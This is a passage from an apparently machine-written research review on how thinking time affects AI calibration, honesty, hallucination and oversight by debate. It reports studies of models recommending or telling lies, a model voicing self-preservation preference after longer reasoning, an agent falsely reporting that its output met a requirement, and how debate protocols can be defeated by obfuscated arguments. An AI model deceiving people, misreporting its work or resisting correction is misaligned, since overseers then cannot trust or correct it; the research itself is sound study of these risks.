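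Averaging works poorly for an agent that acts in the world. As Hägele and colleagues point out, many actions are irreversible, so the agent cannot try a task nine times and average the results.

Taking a majority vote is riskier than averaging probabilities, which cannot raise the expected squared error. If a model is right in 40 percent of its runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a vote among five runs is right 32 percent of the time. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that combining several samples by majority vote lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.7 percent, and that the model failed on 23 percent of the easy problems it had solved with a single sample.

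### Objections to the variance share

Critics of the study by Hägele and colleagues argue that splitting runs at the median length does not fully remove the influence of the question. On a question with four options, short plausible arguments may exist for only two, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. Answers from long runs would then vary more whichever model did the reasoning, and the result would reflect the questions more than the models. The experiment with set budgets is less open to this objection because it compares all the runs at one setting with all the runs at another.

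Another objection is that variance can make up a large share of the error even when the error is tiny. If the variance is 0.001 and the squared bias is 0.000001, the share is 99.9 percent, although the model is almost always right. Suppose a model must name one option and always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. Its variance share on that question, measured by squared error, equals its accuracy, so the share is 60 percent if the model is right 60 percent of the time and 99 percent if it is right 99 percent of the time. The share makes sense only alongside the total error, because an overseer who demanded a low share would prefer a model that always makes the same mistake.

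Hägele and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In the paper, they acknowledge that sorting questions by length also sorts them by difficulty, and that their experiments do not test why longer runs vary more. They also state that a model can have a lower error and a higher variance share at once. After the criticism, they conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their first summary had overstated what the results imply for AI safety. In the revised summary, they describe the relation between a model's intelligence and its variance share as inconsistent.

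They still think their most robust finding is that failures on long tasks tend to come mostly from variance. They take this as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics reply that a 2025 model's errors on science questions are weak evidence of how a far more capable system with its own aims would fail. The method also requires a known right answer, so it cannot measure bias towards a goal that nobody has identified.

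### Does longer thinking cause overconfidence?

A stable model can still be badly overconfident. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, often ten, find the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Overconfidence in one band cannot cancel underconfidence in another, so the calibration error is never smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy.

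In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) proposed that calibration error follows a U-shape as thinking time increases, first falling and then rising. In their model, the first few words of reasoning commit a language model to an answer, and everything it writes afterwards supports that answer, so its confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same.

They tested this on 47 trick questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They told it to answer directly or to reason a little, a moderate amount or a lot. They also ran a larger model, but only without reasoning. The table shows the small model's results, with average confidence calculated from the other columns.

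| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported calibration error rises and then falls, the reverse of a U-shape, and is lowest with the most reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge the mismatch. A more serious problem is that every figure in the last column is smaller than the gap beside it, which is impossible under their formula. If the gaps are correct, overconfidence was worst with no reasoning.

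The sample is also weak, because only 42 percent of the responses contained both an answer and a confidence that the researchers could score, and a model may be less likely to give a usable number when it is unsure. Stated confidence hardly changes, as is common in small models, so almost all the change in the gap comes from accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked simply for a percentage, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

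An earlier experiment varied the thinking budget more finely. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, took 300 statements from United Nations climate reports in which scientists labelled their confidence as low, medium, high or very high. They hid the labels and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model overstated the scientists' confidence by 6 percent with no thinking and by 21.3 percent with a budget of 384 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 41.7 to 45.0 percent with a small budget, dropped to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7 percent with the largest budget.

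Lacombe and colleagues tested how well a model could estimate scientists' confidence, and they concluded that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. Calibration usually refers to a model's confidence in its own answers, which they did not ask for. A model could guess "high" too often and still correctly rate its guesses as unreliable. The experiment does show that reasoning cannot replace missing information. Letting the same model search the web raised its best accuracy from 45.0 to 88.3 percent, perhaps partly because a search can turn up the original report with its labels.

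By contrast, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as their chain of thought went on, while models without reasoning training showed no such trend. When the researchers removed parts of the reasoning, they found that exploring alternatives and backtracking contributed most to the improvement. However, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models, finds that training models to think makes them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these remarks often do not predict whether the answer is right.

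Some of the disagreement may come from treating confidence before and after thinking as the same. *CALIBER* (2026) separates them. Before thinking, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, but afterwards it can assess the particular answer it reached. Suppose it solves 70 percent of problems of a given type, so a calibrated forecast before thinking is 70 percent. After thinking, its confidence might be 90 percent in five cases out of seven and 20 percent in the other two. The average is still 70 percent, but its confidence now gives some indication of which answers to trust.

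### Calibrating each budget separately

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) is the strongest of these experiments on calibration and budget, and uses newer models and far more questions. Ding, Yang and Liu gave models from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 families 8,359 multiple-choice test questions, ranging from sorting customer requests to arithmetic, logic and chess. To compare budgets along the same line of reasoning, they let a model write one chain of thought, cut it off at several points, and read the probability the model gave each option letter at each cut.

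Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy stayed close to 62 percent for the first 256 tokens of thinking, then rose to 69 percent at 512 tokens, 77 percent at 1,024 and 83 percent with the full chain of thought of up to 4,096 tokens. Its raw probabilities became more extreme faster than its answers improved, so the longer it thought, the more its raw confidence overstated its accuracy.

Ding and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling. For a question with two options, this method divides the log-odds of an answer by a temperature, which pulls the probability towards one half. They chose the temperature for each budget using separate questions with known answers. It rose from 1.61 with no thinking to 4.07 after the full chain of thought. A raw confidence of 99 percent becomes about 95 percent with no thinking and about 76 percent after the longest thinking.

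With these corrections, the calibration error was between 0.017 and 0.036 at every budget. After 256 tokens, the model was wrong on more than a third of the questions, but it was still well calibrated because its corrected confidence was lower too. A single correction for all budgets would not have worked. For Qwen3.8-27B, the calibration error rose from 0.029 to 0.058 as the budget grew, even with separate temperatures. Ding and colleagues draw no general conclusion about the direction of the curve.

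These results concern the model's internal probabilities, which users of many commercial models can't see, not the confidence it states in words. The calibration is also an average over very different tasks. Full thinking raised accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from 37.5 to 100 percent, but on chess puzzles only from 40.4 to 45.8 percent. A single temperature for both could leave the model underconfident on arithmetic and overconfident on chess. Multicalibration would require the developer to check calibration separately for each kind of question.

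### When more thinking makes answers worse

Accuracy usually improves with thinking time, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which it gets worse. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. The reasoning texts bring up the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers.

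Gema and colleagues varied the reasoning budget they requested, and also compared naturally shorter and longer runs on the same question. As in the later work on variance, the two methods sometimes gave different results. On logic puzzles, several models did better with a larger requested budget, but most did worse in their naturally longer runs. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest runs to 30 percent in its longest, but requesting more reasoning produced no such drop. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on these questions. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, so the failures depend on the kind of question.

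A follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), tested models on ordinary benchmarks with and without distracting material. When distracting material was present, longer runs were less accurate for every model and benchmark. Without it, they were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. This study again compared runs that happened to differ in length, so it does not establish that a smaller budget would have prevented the errors. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when models change their answers and reports that thinking becomes harmful after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

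In more recent models, extra effort often changes little. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on questions about office documents at four thinking levels. Accuracy stayed between 59.1 and 59.8 percent, although the highest level used about twice as much computation as the lowest. *GIM* (2026) estimates the gain from each step up in effort on a common scale of ability. On spatial and intuitive tasks, going from low to medium added 0.42, while going from medium to high added only about 0.12. The gains on logical reasoning were more even, at 0.31 and then 0.26.

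*CLASHarness* (2026) tested still newer models on computer tasks that bring several agents into conflict. Going from low to high effort raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 7.0 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.7. Claude Opus 5 gained only 1.7 points, which could be chance. At high effort it completed 33 tasks that it had failed at low effort, but failed 23 that it had completed at low effort. Some of these results would probably have changed even if the researchers had repeated the test at the same effort setting. These three studies measured success but not calibration, so they do not show whether the newest commercial models can detect when extra effort has helped.

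### What can be required after little or no thinking

A model can meet a limit on its error rate with no thinking time if it may decline to answer. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to set a confidence threshold so that, with 95 percent probability, at most 5 percent of the answers above it would be wrong on similar questions. Without any chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B gave answers above the threshold to 24.5 percent of the test questions, and 3.9 percent of those answers were wrong. The other questions went on to longer thinking, but if there had been no time for that, the model could have declined to answer them.

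The number of questions a model can answer under a given error limit depends on the model and its thinking budget. Without thinking, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B could not answer any questions under the 5 percent limit. The guarantee is only probabilistic, so the error rate can exceed the limit. With a 10 percent limit, Qwen3.8-27B was wrong on 10.5 percent of the answers it gave.

A developer can easily remove most of the variation between runs by making the model choose the most probable token every time, but this turns the variance into bias and leaves the model no better informed. A more useful requirement is that an answer should stay the same under changes that should not matter. Models often fail this requirement when they answer without thinking first. When Ding and colleagues moved the options to different positions in the list, Qwen3.5-27B's preferred answer changed at least once on 37.5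 percent of the questions. Averaging over the orders removed much of this effect and raised accuracy from 62.2 to 64.2 percent. It takes only one short extra pass for each additional option.

A developer who gives a model a longer budget might still want it to stop as soon as it is confident. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that confidence at a single moment is a poor signal for when to stop. On hard mathematics problems, a small model was right 44 percent of the time when it stopped at its first confident answer, compared with 55 percent when it finished its reasoning. Their method also checks whether the answer has stayed the same over several recent steps. It saved 25 to 30 percent of the tokens on average and kept accuracy within 1 to 2 percentage points of full reasoning. But an answer can also stay the same because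 the model keeps making the same mistake, and if the model is confident in that answer, the method would miss the error.

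## Experiments on thinking time and honesty

A well-calibrated model can still mislead people, for example by claiming to have made a check that it skipped. Honesty, the match between a reasoner's statements and its own state, involves four separate demands:

- Do not assert what you disbelieve.
- Do not state more confidence than you have.
- Decline to answer when you do not know.
- Say if your thinking was cut short, and what you left unchecked.

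### What the demands cost

Suppose the reasoner with ten seconds to decide whether 8,633 is prime has tried dividing by 2, 3 and 5. It needs 21 more divisions to find the answer, but it can already reply, "I tried 2, 3 and 5, then ran out of time, and I put the chance at 0.4." This reply only requires it to remember the last prime it tried and its current estimate. If the number had 600 digits, the search for factors might never finish, but the honest reply would be just as short.

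Honesty takes this little computing time only if "disbelieve" has a narrow meaning. If a reasoner disbelieves everything that conflicts with its other beliefs, it has to work out all their consequences to avoid asserting something it disbelieves. A more practical definition is that its belief is the answer it would give to the same question, with the same computing time, if nothing depended on the reply. Comparing a statement with that belief takes about as much computing time as producing one extra answer. The MASK benchmark similarly elicits a model's beliefs first and then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes.

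A reasoner with a confidence of 0.6 can report that number with almost no computation, even if the evidence supports only 0.4. Calibrating the number takes more work, but a developer can do that in advance, as Ding and colleagues did for each budget. The reasoner then only has to compare its confidence with a threshold to decide whether to decline a question. It could avoid false assertions by declining every question, so it must also answer the questions it can.

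One objection is that a reasoner may have poor access to its own state, so finding out what it believes could take as much work as solving any other problem. Researchers can test this by checking whether models become more honest with more thinking time, and whether they show signs of recognizing their own ignorance before they start thinking.

### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave language models everyday dilemmas in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote some of the dilemmas themselves and added financial costs for honesty to others from an existing collection.

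The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. In the forced condition, they read the probabilities each model gave the option letters A and B immediately after the dilemma. In the reasoning condition, they told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or set no length, and then read the same probabilities.

When they had to answer immediately, the models favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time, and less often as honesty meant losing more. They were more likely to choose it after reasoning, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but it made almost no difference whether its thinking level was low, medium or high.

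More computation may not be the whole explanation. The instruction to reason often changed a deceptive answer to an honest one before the model had written any reasoning. The effect also depended on the model as much as on the dilemma. Of the dilemmas where reasoning changed a deceptive answer to an honest one in at least one of two models, an average of only 17 percent showed that change in both.

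Yuan and colleagues tested whether the models' reasoning led them to honesty by having Gemini 3 Flash predict the final choice from the largest Gemma model's chains of thought. They removed the end of each text, where the Gemma model stated its decision, which left about 1,000 words on average. Gemini correctly identified 97 percent of the texts that ended in an honest recommendation but only 53 percent of those that ended in a deceptive one, a figure they describe as no better than chance.

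The texts are more informative than that description suggests. The reader predicted deception for 53 percent of the deceptive texts and 3 percent of the honest ones. Half of the sample was honest, so its predictions of deception were right about 95 percent of the time. The deceptive texts it missed looked like honest ones, often because they listed the advantages and disadvantages of both options without favouring either. In a replication that kept the first 1,000 words of each text, the readers identified 70 to 81 percent of the deceptive texts and 93 to 99 percent of the honest ones, though some of those texts probably included the decision.

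Deceptive answers also changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled new reasoning or added random noise to the model's internal activity. The researchers suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal states, so a model that keeps reasoning tends to end up there.

Some of this asymmetry would arise for any uncommon answer. If a model chose honesty at random 80 percent of the time on every dilemma, resampling would change 80 percent of its deceptive answers and only 20 percent of its honest ones. This explanation fits other tests less well. The researchers took pairs of internal states from Gemma 3 12B that led to the same choice, and moved gradually from one state to the other. The model kept its choice along all 192 paths for honest pairs and 161 of 192 for deceptive pairs. Qwen3 4B showed no such difference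 until the researchers added noise.

The experiment measures which option a model recommends in an invented dilemma, not whether the model itself lies. A model that advises someone to correct their manager might still make a false claim about its own work. The researchers acknowledge that a model might behave differently under real pressure.

### Whether untruths take more thinking

Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", who answers without regard for the truth. Telling the truth took 10 percent fewer reasoning tokens than lying for Gemma 4 E4B, 51 percent fewer for GPT-OSS-120B and 68 percent fewer for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28 percent of its runs as a truth-teller but only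 6 percent of its runs as a liar.

A liar has to find the right answer, reject it and choose among three wrong ones. That would explain the extra tokens. But Morales and colleagues had expected the bullshitter to need the fewest tokens, since it can ignore the truth, and it used about as many as the liar in two models and 29 percent more in Qwen. The models may have used many of the extra tokens to work out how to play a strange role, or to reconcile it with their training to be honest. The comparison also uses averages over many answers, so it does not show whether token counts can identify a single lie.

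People also take longer to lie than to tell the truth, according to a 2017 meta-analysis that Morales and colleagues cite. Valerio Capraro reported in 2017, and again with Jonathan Schulz and David Rand in 2019, that time pressure makes people more honest in deception games. Both findings would make sense if the truth comes to mind first and people need time to construct a profitable lie. The models in the DeepMind experiment instead became more honest with more time. But the people were deciding whether to deceive another player, while the models were recommending what someone else should do.

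Models that play such games themselves can look more like people. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose between two options and then send a message to an opponent who had not yet chosen. The instructions did not suggest lying. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Mistral Small misstated their choice substantially more often than the ordinary versions. The four reasoning models whose reasoning Taylor and Bergen examined also wrote more of it before a false message than before a true one.

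Neither result shows that a larger budget causes deception. The reasoning versions had received different training, and Taylor and Bergen describe their evidence as only correlational. Lying could also have caused the longer texts, if lies take more tokens to prepare. *Evolving Deception* (2026) also reports that reasoning models told more elaborate lies in competitive play, though they did not win more often. Bluffing is a sensible strategy in these games, so better reasoning may help a model find it. In the dilemmas, however, nothing rewarded the model for recommending deception.

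Telling a model to be honest also has mixed effects. The reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced false messages in 8 of Taylor and Bergen's 18 models. But *Trilemma* (2026), which tests agents with confidential information to protect, found no benefit from adding a paragraph about honesty to the instructions. Of 100 agents, 28 made false claims with the paragraph, compared with 30 without it. Another 38 misdirected without making a false claim, compared with 34.

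Sometimes a model's answer changes with the length of its reasoning, and nobody can tell which answer is honest. Gema and colleagues asked models about self-preservation. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny any preference for it when answering without reasoning, but expressed one more often as its reasoning got longer, while most other models' answers stayed stable. If Claude Sonnet 4 does have this preference, its answers after longer reasoning are more honest, but the researchers had no independent evidence of what it prefers. They recommend testing safety at every reasoning length, because a test with short reasoning can miss what a model says after longer reasoning.

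### Why more thinking can produce more false answers

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models factual questions, such as who won a particular award in 2010, without letting them search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They varied the thinking time by changing the effort setting, changing the token budget, or adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue.

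For most models, more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucinations. On the SimpleQA benchmark, the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini.

These changes came mainly from how often the models chose to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that are wrong. Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions after brief thinking and gets 20 wrong. After longer thinking, it attempts 65 and gets 44 wrong. It now has one more right answer but more than twice as many wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found that, of the questions gpt-oss-20b got wrong only at high effort, it had declined to answer 95 percent at low effort. Grok-3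 mini improved mainly because it answered less often. On 93 percent of the questions where it stopped hallucinating, it declined to answer instead of finding the right answer.

The reasoning texts suggest how a tentative guess becomes an answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b guesses that an award "maybe" dates from 2005, invents supporting details and ends up fairly sure. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that the wrong answer that the model eventually gave first appeared 46 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17 percent at high effort. The reasoning was much longer at high effort, so the answer probably appeared after more tokens, but a much larger share of the reasoning came after it.

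Thinking cannot supply a fact that training left out. If a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday, every day of the year is equally likely as far as it can tell, and rereading its own guesses will not change that. Zhao and colleagues express this limit as

Pr(not correct) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m,

where m is the number of equally likely answers and I is the information that the trained model contains about the right one. With 365 possible birthdays and no information, the bound is 0.88, whatever the thinking time. (The true figure here is 364/365, so the bound is loose.) It counts "I don't know" as not correct, so it limits accuracy but not honesty. A model that cannot name the birthday can still avoid a false answer by declining.

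More thinking helps when it brings in information or makes better use of what the model has. With a search tool, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of hard research questions rose from 41 to 53 percent as it thought for longer, and its hallucination rate fell from 17 to 8 percent. Without the tool, accuracy did not change and the hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. A short amount of thinking can also help a great deal. On SimpleQA, an average of 477 reasoning tokens raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20 to 41 percent and cut its hallucination rate from 25 to 15 percent. A requirement to avoid false answers might therefore be easier to meet with a little thinking than with none or a lot.

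Combining several short attempts worked better than one long one. Taking a majority vote over up to 15 attempts reduced hallucinations in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested this way, mostly because "I don't know" was more often the majority answer. But 15 attempts took 15 times as much computation as one, and accuracy barely changed for most of the models.

### Whether models know when to decline

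*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that nobody could answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unknown weight. Models with extra training in reasoning declined such questions 24 percent less often, on average, than the models they were based on. When the researchers let one of these models think longer, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but it declined unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for giving definite answers.

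A more recent study, *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), tests whether the models detect that a question is missing information. In one example, a 36-minute phone call costs less per minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the initial rate. Li and Gu trained a simple classifier to identify such questions from the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier scored a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one about 96 percent of the time.

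In nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, the model's chain of thought also explicitly identified the gap, but in 42.7 percent of those cases the model made up an answer anyway. Both happened in about a third of all the unanswerable cases.

A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions the model handled correctly from 47 to 75 percent, and cut its average reasoning on them from 4,524 to 1,647 tokens. Ten training steps on the phone problem alone raised the share to 86 percent without any instruction. After this training, the model identified a gap and then ignored it only 4.5 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so the training seems to have taught the model to act on what it had already detected. The training also made the model slightly too cautious, and accuracy on answerable questions fell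 from 90.6 to 87.1 percent.

This is good evidence against the objection that self-knowledge takes too much work, at least for questions with missing information. A classifier trained on labelled questions shows only that the model contains the information, but the effect of the two-sentence instruction shows that the model can often use it. Declining to answer even saves computation. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that a method for helping reasoning models abstain reduced their token use on unanswerable questions by 30 to 50 percent.

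The objection is stronger for obscure facts, because a model may have learned something false and have no internal sign of the error. Li and Gu accept that their method would not help in such cases. Still, gpt-oss-20b declined many questions at low effort that it answered wrongly at high effort, so it had some usable signal that its answers would be unreliable after only a little reasoning.

### Reporting unfinished work

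The software that runs a model counts its tokens, so it can tell the user when the model has reached its cap, and the model doesn't have to do any extra thinking. But to list what remains unchecked, the model needs to keep a record. Reserving 100 tokens for this would use about 1 percent of an 8,192-token cap. The list should cover only checks that the model started or planned, because a list of everything it did not check would be endless.

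Models do not reliably report on their own that their thinking was cut short. When Zhao and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to 256 tokens, it reached the limit while trying to recall the amount of a bail bond and answered "I don't know". That answer was honest, but it did not mention the cutoff. With 512 tokens, the model gave a confident wrong answer.

High effort does not guarantee an accurate report either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents check their own work more at higher effort, but this does not reliably improve results. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the automatic check at low effort. At its highest effort, it reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the checker found that it did not.

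A model also cannot report a problem it never notices. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes tasks in which a shared workspace contains a problem that is nobody's job to fix. On the tasks it could solve alone, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned the problem in 5 percent of its failed runs at the default effort and in none at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26 percent more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace.

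## Checking a reasoner that has more compute than the checker

A model that overlooks a problem will not warn the overseer about it, so the overseer has to check the model's work. The overseer usually has less time or compute for the check than the model had for the work. A person might have ten minutes to review what a model did over several hours, or a small model might have to check the output of a large one. A requirement that the reasoner can meet within its budget is of little use if the overseer can't check it within a smaller one.

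### Asking for the worlds behind the numbers

Every coherent list of k probabilities has a short certificate, a set of at most k + 1 weighted worlds that reproduces the probabilities. Checking these worlds is fast but finding them may be slow, so an overseer can require the reasoner to supply them along with its probabilities. If the overseer instead accepts any probabilities until it finds a Dutch book, the party with less time has the harder task, and even a valid Dutch book can be hard to confirm.

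Sampling can shorten the check further. Suppose a model outputs probabilities for 200 claims, with a list of a million equally weighted worlds to support them. Comparing each probability with the fraction of worlds where the claim is true would take 200 million evaluations. By Hoeffding's inequality, an overseer who draws 2,120 of the worlds at random can be 99 percent confident of estimating all 200 fractions to within 0.05, using only 424,000 evaluations. The model's list must be final before the overseer draws the sample.

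A reasoner that answers every question by counting over a stored sample can meet this requirement with almost no extra computation, because it already has the worlds. A reasoner that reached coherent probabilities another way may be unable to find suitable worlds before the deadline, and would then fail the audit despite being coherent. The worlds show only that the probabilities are coherent, and even a dogmatist can supply its single world. But an overseer who reads a few of the worlds may notice something they would miss by looking only at the probabilities, such as that every stock rises by 150 percent in all of them.

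### Debate with a limited judge

Many tasks have no certificate that a person could check in a few minutes. A long contract, for example, is sound only if every passage is, and each passage calls for human judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate such questions. Each model looks for flaws in the other's case until the dispute narrows to a point small enough for a person to judge. The three researchers put no limit on the debaters' computing time in their analysis.

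*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) added that limit. It models the task as a procedure of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. One model, the solver, carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Another model, the critic, disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the steps before it, and an honest critic can find it by repeating the work. If every step is right, a dishonest critic has no wrong step to point to.

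For a task that takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, little more than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. The judge needs time on the order of l log T, where l is the length of one question put to a person, and the number of human judgements is fixed however long the task is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts exactly how much of such a debate a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing time. For a circuit of about a million logical operations, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the operation the critic disputes, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs.

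People do not always give the same answer to the same question, and small differences can add up over a long task. The 2023 paper therefore also covers procedures with a sensitivity K, where shifting the chance of each human answer by at most ε shifts the chance of the final answer by at most about Kε. In one example, the solver reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study after estimating that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks human raters, and the solver wins if the fraction who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

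The number of judgements now grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the paper's formula requires the judge to draw about 20 million samples for the disputed step. A version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants. The judge makes these judgements during training. In later use, people accept the solver's answer unless the critic objects.

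The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Both models must accurately predict how people would judge any step, and people must be right about the steps they judge, apart from random variation. The solver must also be able to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out the whole argument is often impractical, so the solver might instead divide a claim into subclaims and let the critic choose one to examine. Suppose a dishonest solver asserts that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both models can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But they would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.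 The critic has to guess, and will probably choose a range where the solver's claim is true. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two models. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each but no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, a human judges the subclaim. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, and it becomes a penalty of the same size if the prover gets the direction wrong.

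In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9. A prover that can't find the factor either will probably pick a range without one, where 0.9 is off by only 0.1. If it splits that range into ten again, the error will be 0.01 at most. The prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

This protocol penalizes the estimator for incoherence. In each round, the estimator must give a joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims, which implies a probability for the claim they support. If it gave that claim 0.9 in the previous round and its new distribution implies 0.6, the prover can earn a reward by stating that 0.9 was too high. The prover thus acts as a bounded critic. To show that an estimator can withstand this critic, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a form of outcome indistinguishability, the guessing game with real and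 simulated outcomes.

The estimator needs more computing time than the prover, by a factor on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round, n the length of the question, d the number of rounds and η the error allowed in the prover's average reward. The part that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims but about 10.7 billion for ten, so the two models' budgets are comparable only if each claim has very few subclaims. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It constructs one by a method that requires the true answers, so in practice developers would have to find one by training.

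An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works, ρ is 4 if two thirds of them do, because reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, ρ is 50, because overturning any one of those 50 reverses the majority. When ten subclaims must all be true, as in many mathematical proofs, ρ is 10.

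Without stability, the estimator can defeat a correct argument by slightly underestimating the probability of each part. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, but a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. In July 2026 they revised the paper to correct an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

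*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that works for the same stable arguments but gives a guarantee for every question. The critic either wins by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, using calculated weights. Suppose the solver claims that most studies are favourable because two thirds are, when in fact most are not. At least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable are wrongly counted, so the critic has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them. If every subclaim has to be broken down in the same way, the chance of following false claims through five levels is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates expose the solver with 99 percent probability. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. The paper also proves that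 no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

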